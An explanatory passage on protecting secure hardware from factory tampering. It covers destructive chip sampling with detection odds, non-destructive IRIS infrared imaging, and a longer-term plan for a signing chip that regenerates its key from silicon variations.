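A factory could add a hidden circuit to an open design or copy the secrets it puts in the fuses. The lab can limit the damage from a copied secret by setting up the device in person, recording its public key and creating the share only after delivery. These steps don't help against a hidden circuit that leaks the share later.

A lab can look for such a circuit by removing a chip's layers one by one and photographing them under an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the lab can check only a sample. If a factory altered 10% of a batch, inspecting 20 chips at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it altered a single chip in a batch of 1,000, the chance would be 2%. It is hard for the factory to target the lab with a single altered chip if the lab buys ordinary stock through a reseller and picks a chip at random.

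A method called IRIS inspects a chip without damaging it. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip if the packaging leaves that side exposed. The images show large blocks but not the individual transistors of a modern chip, so they reveal big additions better than small changes. The lab also needs a trustworthy image to compare them with, and the published logic doesn't include the factory's final layout.

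*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes the Trustless TEE Initiative, a longer-term plan to combine open silicon and IRIS with a signing chip that never stores its key. The chip would regenerate the key from tiny physical variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy. Developing the chip alone is a four-year programme, and the initiative's full enclave still needs a feasibility study.
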